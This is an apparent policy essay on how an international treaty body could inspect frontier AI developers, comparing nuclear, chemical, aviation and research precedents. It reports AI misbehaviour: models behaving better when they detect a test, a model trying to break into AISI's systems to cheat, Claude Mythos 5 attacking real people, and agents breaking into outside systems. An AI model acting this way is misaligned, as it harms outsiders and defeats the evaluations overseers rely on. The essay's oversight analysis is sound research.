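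Another gap arises when developers build on an existing model. Adapting a model to a new purpose typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train it. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, that is at most 29 days on 1,000 chips. Developers can also use a large model to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. Ansari relays a scheme in which a company trains a model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells a smaller model distilled from it. A rule that applied only to products would miss the larger model, but a treaty that covered training would catch it, provided the company trained it in a country that inspectors could enter.

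### Copies of the weights

Nuclear accounting works because plutonium can't be copied, so any that leaves one store must end up somewhere else. Inspectors can't track model weights this way, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

Copying is also fast. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. That fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in about 13 minutes. Ansari notes that files this large are somewhat easier to protect than smaller ones, because an unusual transfer may attract attention. That helps a company's security staff, but not an inspector who arrives six months later.

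An agency could record the cryptographic hash of a model it had tested and later use it to check that the company was running that model and not another. The hash is a short string of characters calculated from the whole file of weights, and two different files will practically never have the same one. Because changing a single number in the weights changes the hash, inspectors couldn't use it to track altered copies. It also wouldn't show how many exact copies exist.

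Inspectors could also examine how well a company guards its model weights. The third of RAND's five security levels is meant to stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached it.

None of this applies once a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, as many do. Nobody can recall them, and users can strip out the protections or retrain the model. Afina and Lewis thought the growth of open-source AI might make the technology impossible to contain. They are right about models already public. An agency with power over releases could insist on testing new models first, but it would have only one opportunity to test each model and would have to anticipate the dangerous uses.

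### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

If inputs are poor guides, inspectors could try to measure a model's ability directly. But, as Belfield explains, regulators often learn what a model can do only after the developer has trained it or even released it. OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity would partly avoid this problem, because developers can measure perplexity throughout training.

To find a model's perplexity, a tester gives it text it hasn't seen and records the probability it assigned to each word, or piece of a word, that came next. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gave it one in two has a perplexity of 2, which is better. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training a model to predict an enormous body of text, and that better prediction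 is therefore the trend to watch. OpenAI published its own scores with the article, although they help competitors judge how its models compare.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanks OpenAI for sharing this measure and wants other developers to do the same, but he sees two obvious problems. The first is that scores from different companies aren't directly comparable, partly because their models split text into pieces differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with 500 bits of uncertainty in total, but one splits it into 250 pieces and the other into 200. The first has 2 bits per piece and a perplexity of 4, while the second has 2.5 bits per piece and a perplexity of about 5.7. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would solve this part of the problem. It wouldn't correct for differences in training data,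 since a model trained mostly on computer code will do badly on novels for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous it is.

The second, more serious problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, though GPT-5.2 came nearly three years later and was far more capable. Mowshowitz concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and from teaching models to reason. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

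Pretraining has since begun to matter again, with a large improvement between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, so the same limit would now be stopping models. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI risk, suspects the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits it tested on a small amount of text.

Perplexity has one clear advantage over a count of operations. If a better algorithm gets the same result from a tenth of the compute, the count falls but the perplexity doesn't change. A staff member at METR, which evaluates advanced models, prefers perplexity for this reason. Mowshowitz treats it as one useful measure among several, which seems about right.

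A limit would also change companies' incentives. Companies now want good scores, but a company close to the limit would want a bad one, and could get it by handing over an earlier version of the model. Inspectors would need to bring their own secret text, choose which saved copy to test, and confirm that the copy came from the training run in question. Confirming that would depend on the methods for replaying training, which are unfinished.

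### Tests that a model can recognise

Perplexity doesn't measure how a model behaves. To test behavior, testers put the model in staged situations, such as one where it could finish a task faster by breaking a rule, and watch what it does. These tests assume that the model would act the same way outside the test, an assumption that is getting weaker. Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem when they weigh a drum of plutonium, because its weight doesn't depend on whether they are in the room.

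Anthropic has used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs that the model was treating a situation as a test and letting that shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found this in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, an inspector wouldn't know how far to correct the results.

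One small experiment suggests that the correction could be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the related model Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it, but in 7% when the instructions also said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. An inspector who announced the test would have found about a fifth of the cheating. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one rather artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

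Tests of ability can go wrong too, because a model that finds the answers by cheating hasn't shown that it can do the work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) once ran a hacking test that a faulty set-up had made impossible to complete. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimums because its detection software may miss some cases.

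Bad behaviour in a test is still good evidence of a real fault. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with AISI's test. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. In reruns, it often attacked even in cases where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat such behaviour as evidence of a real fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

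An inspectorate could therefore rely on these tests more to fail a model than to pass one. Inspectors who see a model help with a weapon or attack a stranger's computer have evidence against it, but they learn much less from perfect behavior, especially if the model suspected a test. This is a problem for any treaty that requires developers to prove a model safe before they go further, because a clean test record is the proof they would most easily produce.

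Inspectors could also look for evidence in how a model behaves in ordinary use. Developers commonly have one AI system monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning text it writes as it plans them. But several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on the institute's pre-release tests of models.

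## Whether inspectors can know enough without the developers

Monitoring a model in use also depends on its developer, which keeps the logs and employs most of the people who can interpret them. A right to enter the developer's building would not by itself let inspectors learn what they need without the developer's help.

### The expertise argument

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that this problem is much harder for AI than for nuclear material. An IAEA inspector can count centrifuges and measure uranium without being able to build a bomb. Rost believes that an inspector must be about as capable as an AI system to judge what it can do.

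The argument starts from the premise that overseers must be able to evaluate for themselves what they oversee. Nuclear inspectors do this with instruments. AI testers can show that a model has an ability, but they can't prove that it lacks one, and the more capable the model, the more they are likely to miss. The UK AI Security Institute has already found that models can complete hacking tasks at the level of a professional with more than ten years' experience. Even if the developer disclosed everything, testers might not understand the information, and the model might behave differently when it detected a test.

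Rost also scores six systems of oversight on six requirements from political theory, such as accountability and whether outsiders can correct or stop the system. IAEA safeguards score well on accountability because inspectors can measure things. AI companies' voluntary commitments fail on four of the six. These scores are one person's judgement, and Rost concedes that the companies' commitments are both the weakest institution in the sample and the one covering the most capable models, so the comparison can't show whether the weak institution or the models' capability explains the low scores.

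I think the argument is too strong. A poor chess player can tell that a program beats grandmasters by watching it win, and an inspector who couldn't break into a server can still see that a model has done so. Comparable skill matters when the inspector wants to conclude that a model *can't* do something. A model that fails to design a dangerous virus might have succeeded if a better tester had given it better tools or instructions, or trained it a little further. Unfortunately, a treaty that allowed only models without certain abilities would require inspectors to reach this kind of conclusion.

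Inspectors could partly make up for knowing less than the developer by putting the burden of proof on the developer. Drug regulators, for example, don't need to be able to invent a drug. The company runs the trials, and the regulator refuses approval if it finds the evidence unconvincing. But the company also decides what to investigate, so the regulator's staff need enough skill to notice what is missing.

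### Checks that need less expertise

| What inspectors want to establish | Skill they need | What they need from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips a site has | Counting and bookkeeping | Entry to the site |
| Whether model weights are well guarded | Ordinary computer security | Access to systems and staff |
| What happened in an incident | Investigation | Logs, and honest reports |
| That a model can do something dangerous | Enough to recognise the result | Access to the model |
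| That a model can't do it | Close to that of the best developers | The model, its training records and a lot of compute |

Counting chips doesn't require the developers' expertise, though the counts reveal little about what a model can do. Security audits mostly don't require it either. A competent network engineer who knew nothing about AI could have found the mistake behind the break-ins by Anthropic's models. But a human auditor might miss a weakness that a very capable model would find.

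Inspectors need not rely solely on the developer for incident records when someone outside the company has been harmed, because the victim holds part of the evidence. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics without authorisation. In November the government responded with a plan for an AI safety regulator, rapid incident reporting and compulsory independent evaluations, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*. The government expects to legislate in early 2027. A near miss inside a company has no outside victim, so a reporting rule relies on the company to report itself. To find near misses that the company doesn't report, inspectors would need a right to search its logs.

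### What only the developers have

Developers have the unreleased models, the training records, the staff who remember why the models were trained as they were, and most of the compute that a thorough test would need.

Compute matters because dangerous behaviour can be rare. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong once in 10,000 tasks. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a tester has to run about 30,000 tasks. At $10 a task, that would cost $300,000 for a single kind of misbehaviour. A developer whose model does a million such tasks a day would have about 100 new examples in its logs each day. Inspectors might learn more from those logs than from any test they could afford.

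METR, a non-profit, has obtained some of this material by asking. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies then approved which of that non-public information METR could disclose. Three evaluations listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* had no company involvement. All three were of Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download, whereas an outside tester needs permission to evaluate a closed model.

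OpenAI went further on 16 November 2026, when it signed agreements with four outside assessors who will work inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the terms. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, partly to check whether training has given models a reason to work secretly against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It will set its own priorities within the access OpenAI gives it.

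Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything based on what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can say so.

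These terms are fairly good, given that no law required them. Mowshowitz is glad of them but finds that they fall short of the employee-like access Sam Altman promised in September. The rule on conversations is the weakest point. An engineer's remark that a safety test was badly done might be the most useful thing Apollo hears, and the hardest to prove without OpenAI's help.

### How dependence leads to capture

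Capture means that an overseer has come to serve the interests of those it oversees, which can happen without bribery. If an evaluator tests models from three developers and one stops cooperating after a harsh report, the evaluator loses a third of its material. Its staff might reasonably decide that a gentler report that keeps access for next year does more good than a harsh one that loses it, and they could make the same decision every year.

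Money makes this worse. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies have given it access and free use of their models. That removes one pressure, but companies could still withdraw access. Another of OpenAI's new assessors, Goodfire, will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down, but some evaluators would accept such an offer.

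Secrecy makes capture hard to detect, because readers who can't see the evidence can't tell whether a reassuring report is accurate or too lenient. Giving several evaluators the same access would help, because each would know that another might publish what it left out.

A treaty inspectorate would not need the companies' money, but it would need skilled staff, and most people with the right skills have worked for a developer or might want to. Jasmine Wang led a team at the UK AI Security Institute before 2025, then returned to OpenAI. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo before joining OpenAI. Such moves are usually a warning sign of capture. But both later urged OpenAI to give outsiders more access, so people who move this way can also bring an inspector's habits into a company.

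### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Wang, Balesni and a third safety employee, Tomek Korbak, around the start of October 2026. In late August, METR had published a detailed report on the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI had asked it to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact for that investigation, and Balesni also worked on it.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It also alleged a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It has not disclosed the specific violations.

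Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, adds that the company was still developing its policies for such an investigation while Korbak worked on it, and that he tried to follow them as they stood.

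The facts are different in the other two cases. Wang says OpenAI told her it fired her for accessing an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been given access for recruiting and had asked for it to be removed, and she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

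The accounts of Korbak's case are less contradictory than they look, because an employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still tell it something that a policy forbids. Outsiders have seen neither the policy nor the messages, so they can't judge whether that happened.

The effect on access may be much the same whoever is right. If engineers don't know what they are allowed to tell an outsider, and think a mistake could get them fired, they will probably say less. The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or restrict its work with METR. It has not ended the work, and signed a new agreement with METR in November. Staff could be just as guarded with a treaty inspector, even one with a legal right to be in the building.

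### A regulator run by the industry

One answer to the expertise problem is to have the experts do the oversight themselves. In July, Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry if needed, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers, examines the brokers and can fine or expel them.

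AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the joint effort in September. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but they planned to go ahead alone after a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. They tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

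The body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, but nobody has set out what powers of enforcement it would have. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* that its founders had not decided whether it would test models itself, who could join, or how it would divide the work with CAISI, the US government's testing institute. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments. Under Hassabis's plan the industry would pay, and without a government partner the companies would presumably pay for this version too.

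The candidates for scientific adviser included METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Either would bring expertise. Their candidacy also shows how small the pool is, since the obvious people to run an industry body would otherwise be checking it from outside.

The comparison with FINRA leaves out the government's role, which is the most important part. US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. Even so, in 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor for failing to act against dealers who were coordinating prices at investors' expense, and made it spend $100 million on better enforcement. The AI companies' plan has no equivalent of the SEC, and a member that disliked a ruling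 could apparently leave.

### What the nuclear operators' bodies achieved

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a better precedent than the IAEA. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the control room staff misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, but the lesson hadn't reached the staff at Three Mile Island. By the end of the year the companies that ran American nuclear plants had set up INPO to share such lessons and inspect each other's plants.

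About every two years, an INPO team that includes engineers from other companies spends a couple of weeks at a plant, watching crews work and questioning staff, and then grades the plant from 1 to 5. The grades are confidential, but chief executives hear in front of their peers how their plants compare, and the industry's mutual insurer charges more for badly rated plants. In the early 1980s a typical American reactor shut itself down unexpectedly several times a year, and by the late 1990s it did so less than once a year. Government regulation also tightened in that period, so the improvement can't all be credited to INPO.

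At Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, peer pressure had little effect until the regulator stepped in. INPO had privately criticised the plant's management for years. In March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing report for the company's board, and the top executives left. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of INPO, Joseph Rees concludes that INPO depended on the NRC's backing.

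After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which organises similar reviews worldwide. This is encouraging for AI because it shows companies in rival countries can let each other's engineers in without a treaty. But WANO has no international regulator behind it. The owner of the Fukushima plant was a member, and WANO's reviews had concentrated on how well plants were run, not on whether they could survive a huge tsunami. After the 2011 accident, WANO reviewed plants more often and also covered preparation for severe accidents.

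Peer review addresses the expertise problem because the reviewers run the same kind of plant. It gives up legal independence, but that is tolerable when a separate regulator can close the plant. It also worked between companies that mostly sold electricity in different areas and had few secrets to protect from each other. OpenAI has much more to lose by showing its training methods to an engineer from Google. An AI inspectorate could borrow reviewers from rival developers and put its own staff in charge, but it would probably have to keep those reviewers away from the most valuable material, where they would be most useful.

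### Ways to reduce the dependence, and their costs

Besides making visits, the NRC has stationed its own inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two per site. They can walk in on a night shift, and they see ordinary days as well as the ones the company has prepared for. The NRC has long limited how many years they spend at one plant, to stop them growing too close to the staff. They still miss things. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through almost the whole thickness of the reactor's steel lid. Neither the resident inspectors nor INPO had noticed.

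Resident inspectors at AI companies would be quite cheap. Placing six at each of five developers would take 30 people. At $500,000 each a year, including overheads, they would cost $15 million a year, less than a tenth of what the IAEA spends on verification. The larger concern is that a resident might leak secrets or come to see everything as the company does.

If access were compulsory, inspectors would not have to rely on developers' goodwill. According to Rost, if a developer refuses to let the UK institute test a model before release, no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public. Requiring refusals to be published would take almost no effort. A right of entry takes more, because a government has to legislate for it, defend it in court and protect what inspectors learn. Bills in the US Congress would put government evaluators inside companies, and chemical weapons inspectors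 already work under confidentiality rules that a treaty could adapt.

Inspectors with their own computers would not have to ask a developer to pay for tests. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, 1,000 chips would cost about $17.5 million a year, and 10,000 would cost $175 million, roughly the IAEA's whole verification budget. Testing in a public data centre would also require the developer to send its model's weights there, giving thieves a second place to steal them from. If inspectors instead run their tests on the developer's machines, the developer may see the questions and can train the next model to pass them.

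An inspectorate could borrow staff from developers, as long as they didn't inspect their own employer and had to wait before returning to the industry. The wait would put off good candidates, because a year is a long time to be away from frontier research, but the inspectorate could pay them during it. If each inspector works for four years and then gets a year's salary for staying out of the industry, the payroll rises by a quarter. That seems worth paying, but governments that have refused to raise the IAEA's budget in line with inflation would be hard to persuade.

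Employees can also tell inspectors where to look. California's frontier AI law protects some safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. It doesn't extend that protection to reports made to a private evaluator such as METR or to an international agency. Wider protection would bring more mistaken and malicious reports, which skilled staff would have to sort through, and more leaks of information that is secret for good reasons.

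A treaty would therefore have to require each state to protect people who talk to international inspectors. Otherwise, an engineer who answered a question about an unreleased model could be breaking an employment contract or, in a country that treats such models as national security secrets, committing a crime.

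## Other treaty-based models: ownership, industrial inspection, certification and joint research

A treaty modeled on the IAEA would leave most of this to national governments, because the agency deals with companies only through them. Other international bodies, existing and proposed, have more direct power over companies or avoid them entirely. The most ambitious design, and one of the oldest, is an agency the United States proposed in 1946 that would have taken over the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry.

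### International ownership: the Baruch Plan

Early that year the US State Department asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power utility, led them. The others were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and executives from General Electric, Monsanto and a telephone company. Dean Acheson was the official who oversaw the work, and historians call the result the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

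The consultants concluded that inspection alone would fail. The same plant could make material for a reactor or a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what its owners intended. Scientists good enough to do that would not want to spend their careers policing others. The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors. The authority would also do research, including on weapons. Governments and companies could get licences for safer work, such as making medical isotopes.

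Ownership would have made cheating easier to spot. If only the authority may enrich uranium, anyone else's enrichment plant is a violation, whatever its purpose. The authority also would not have depended on others for technical knowledge, because its own staff would have been doing the most advanced work.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the UN in June 1946. He replaced ownership of the mines with a vaguer "dominion" and added swift penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban bombs and destroy the existing ones first, and settle the details of control later. In December a UN commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet consent the plan went no further, and the Soviet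 Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. The Soviet government would have had to open its territory to an authority in which America's friends could outvote it, while the United States still had the only bombs. The Soviet government also had a secret bomb programme. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that radical plans like this can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, but some of that support may be shallow or cynical.

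Private ownership would be a further obstacle for AI. In 1946 the US government owned its nuclear plants, so no shareholders stood to lose them. An AI authority would have to buy or seize data centres and models from some of the most valuable companies in the world, and it could never be sure that none of them had kept a copy of the weights.

### Inspecting a private industry: the chemical weapons treaty

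The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, leaves chemical plants in private hands, and its agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, inspects them. Unlike the NPT, the treaty exempts none of its 193 members. The United States, Russia and China all accept inspections of their chemical industries.

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals by how useful they are for weapons and how much industry needs them. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks but can be turned into mustard gas in one step. A government must declare any plant that makes or uses more than 1 tonne of it a year, and inspectors may visit if the amount exceeds 10 tonnes. They give 48 hours' notice and can stay for four days. Large plants that make ordinary organic chemicals get five days' notice and a one-day visit. Before the pandemic, the OPCW typically made about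 240 industrial inspections a year.

Companies accepted this partly because they had helped to design it. The American chemical industry's trade association advised the negotiators, and companies hosted trial inspections before the treaty was finished. The rules limit what inspectors may see and forbid them to disclose it. The inspectors' chemical analyser has a restricted mode that reports only substances matching a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty, so a company can let them test a sample without revealing its recipe.

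An AI inspectorate could use the same idea, with software that reports whether a training run exceeded a limit without showing the code. The idea would be harder to apply to a model's capabilities, because much of what an inspector would want to know is what the developer most wants to hide. A chemical inspector, by contrast, can recognise a nerve agent without learning how the company makes its best-selling pesticide.

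The OPCW has no power over companies, so each member has to pass a law that gives inspectors access. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the American law, passed in 1998, as a precedent for making private companies comply with an AI treaty. But that law also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country for analysis. If Congress attached similar conditions to an AI treaty, the president could keep inspectors out of the most important data centres.

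On paper, the OPCW's strongest tool is the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one at any site in another member's territory, and Wasil notes that inspectors can launch it with 12 hours' notice. The accused state has no right to refuse, and only a vote by three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection. Yet no government has asked for one. An accuser risks having to reveal its intelligence sources, provoking a demand in return, and looking foolish if the inspectors find nothing.

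Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and other countries removed and destroyed nearly all of them within about a year. But Syria had not declared everything, and its forces went on using chemical weapons. In 2018 the OPCW's members gave it authority to name those responsible for attacks, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Russia blocked stronger measures in the Security Council, so the Syrian government faced few further penalties. Inspectors got much wider access only after that government fell in December 2024.

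Russia's case is more worrying for AI because Russia is a great power. In 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed the last of the 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons it had declared. Six months later someone poisoned a former Russian spy in England with a nerve agent that Russia had never declared. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it, and nobody requested a challenge inspection. In 2023 Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council in an election. The next year the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine and imposed sanctions, but Wasil found that the OPCW had not opened an official investigation of the alleged violations.

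The OPCW has nonetheless verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. It has also inspected thousands of private plants without a major scandal over trade secrets, and its serious difficulties have come from governments.

### European law: Euratom and the AI Act

Euratom, the nuclear community that six European states founded in 1957, has more direct power over companies. Operators send their accounts to the European Commission, whose inspectors can enter a plant, question its staff and examine its records. If a company keeps the inspectors out, the Commission can get an order from the president of the EU's Court of Justice, or issue one itself when the matter is urgent.

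The Commission can also punish an operator directly by issuing a warning, withdrawing financial or technical help, taking away nuclear material, or putting the company under outside administrators for up to four months. It used that last power in 1990 against Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a fuel maker in Germany that had shipped uranium to the United States without declaring it. Euratom also preserves a little of the 1946 plan by owning, at least on paper, the enriched uranium and plutonium in civil use in the EU, while companies have the right to use them.

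These powers work because the members have agreed to let a common court and executive bind companies on their territory. They did not agree to this for weapons, and French military material is outside the system. A world treaty would probably have no comparable court.

The Commission now has similar powers over AI developers. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can demand documents, request access to a model, including through its source code, and appoint independent experts to test it. Because the law also binds foreign providers that sell in the EU, an international body already has the right to examine American and Chinese models sold there.

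The first big test of these powers may come soon. On 4 December 2026 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month, after both disclosed break-ins by their agents. The Next Web had reported in October that the Commission was asking both companies how they contained and tested their models.

According to the same article, some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Act also requires providers of the largest models to reduce systemic risks that arise from developing them. The companies could answer that they never meant to test in the real world, since the connection to outside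 systems was a mistake. That defence would be weaker for any model already on sale when the test took place.

If the lawyers are right, the Commission would have little power over any model that a developer trained and used internally but never sold. A treaty could close this gap by regulating training, which the AI Act mostly does not cover until a product appears.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

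The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards for civil aviation, audits how well each government oversees its own airlines and airports, and publishes the results. It does not license airlines, and it leaves penalties to other governments. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) judges foreign regulators against ICAO's standards and can bar airlines from countries that fail. China accepts foreign flight crews' licences only if they meet the same standards.

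In May 2021, the FAA downgraded Mexico's aviation regulator. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until the regulator passed reassessment in September 2023. Losing business because of their government's failings gave the airlines a strong reason to want a better regulator.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes the same arrangement for AI. An International AI Organization would certify states rather than companies. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included any AI from an uncertified state, and they could also refuse to sell that state advanced chips. Belfield would rely on the chip ban, which is easier to enforce because customs officers can stop chips but not a model running in a foreign data centre. Trager and colleagues accept that controls on software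 would need further work.

A state might have to write these bans into its own law to be certified. Normally, each government hopes that another will take the trouble to punish a violator. Under this rule, punishment would be automatic, and a government that wanted to spare the violator would have to change its law. Trager and colleagues cite a study which found that international treaties with a trade component were much more likely to have their intended effects. They also admit that if a large market left the arrangement, others might follow and it could collapse.

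National regulators would deal with the companies. In one version, they would license three things:

- any frontier model trained with more than, say, 10²⁴ operations;
- companies that use more than a set amount of compute for training;
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

At realistic training speeds, 1,000 H100 chips can do 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days. A data centre just small enough to escape licensing could therefore train a model that needs a licence, and the regulator would have to catch it through the rules on models or companies.

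The international body would enter a developer's building only if that developer's government asked it to, perhaps because the country was too small to support its own regulator. Trager and colleagues want to keep rival states from using inspections to steal technology, as some are believed to have done through the IAEA. Two of the twelve authors worked at Microsoft, though the paper does not represent their employers' views. The arrangement would suit a company that preferred its home regulator to foreign inspectors, but the concern about theft is legitimate.

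Certification can be only as independent as the national regulators behind it. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the safety approval work for the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. An audit that checks whether a country has the right laws and enough staff could easily miss a regulator that trusts one company too much. The Financial Action Task Force, which certifies countries' controls on money laundering, tries to avoid this problem by also judging whether the controls work. Trager and colleagues suggest doing the same for AI, although auditors would find it hard to judge results when the accident they fear has never happened.

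Certification can be combined with inspection. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes auditing states as somewhat more intrusive than only setting standards for them, and notes that some observers want to go further and have large data centres inspected. An auditor who could visit a few data centres at random would have some evidence that did not come from the regulator being audited.

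Military AI would not be covered, because Trager and colleagues expect agreement on it to be slower and harder to reach. The method also puts less pressure on a country whose AI other countries want to buy. Mexico needed access to the American market, but few governments could easily do without American models.

### Joint research: a "CERN for AI"

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, shows that states can build something together that none of them would pay for alone. Twelve European governments founded it in 1954, and it now has 25 members. Companies sell it magnets and computers but have no vote. Its founding treaty forbids military work and requires it to publish its results. CERN has succeeded as a research laboratory, and physicists used its largest accelerator to discover the Higgs boson in 2012. But it has no authority over other laboratories, and physicists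 elsewhere are free to compete with it.

The proposals for AI would remove that freedom. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the UK's AI institute, has described an "Island", a highly secure site where an international team would do all research on superintelligence. Hassabis has called a "CERN for AI" the best path for the last few years before human-level AI. Wasil points out that such research would have to be illegal everywhere else, so governments would still need a way to detect secret projects. A joint laboratory would therefore not replace an inspectorate.

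The laboratory's great advantage is that its staff would have the weights, training records and experience that outside inspectors have to ask a developer for. They could also help inspectors recognise a forbidden project elsewhere. Commercial competition at the frontier would also stop, at least if the ban on other projects held.

But the international body would then be a frontier developer itself, and state ownership would not make it careful. Its managers would want the project to succeed, the governments funding it would want results for their money, and no rival would exist to expose its mistakes. CERN deals with a milder version of this problem by having two separate teams, with different detectors, check the most important results. An AI laboratory could split its staff similarly, but having another organisation decide whether a model may be trained would be safer.

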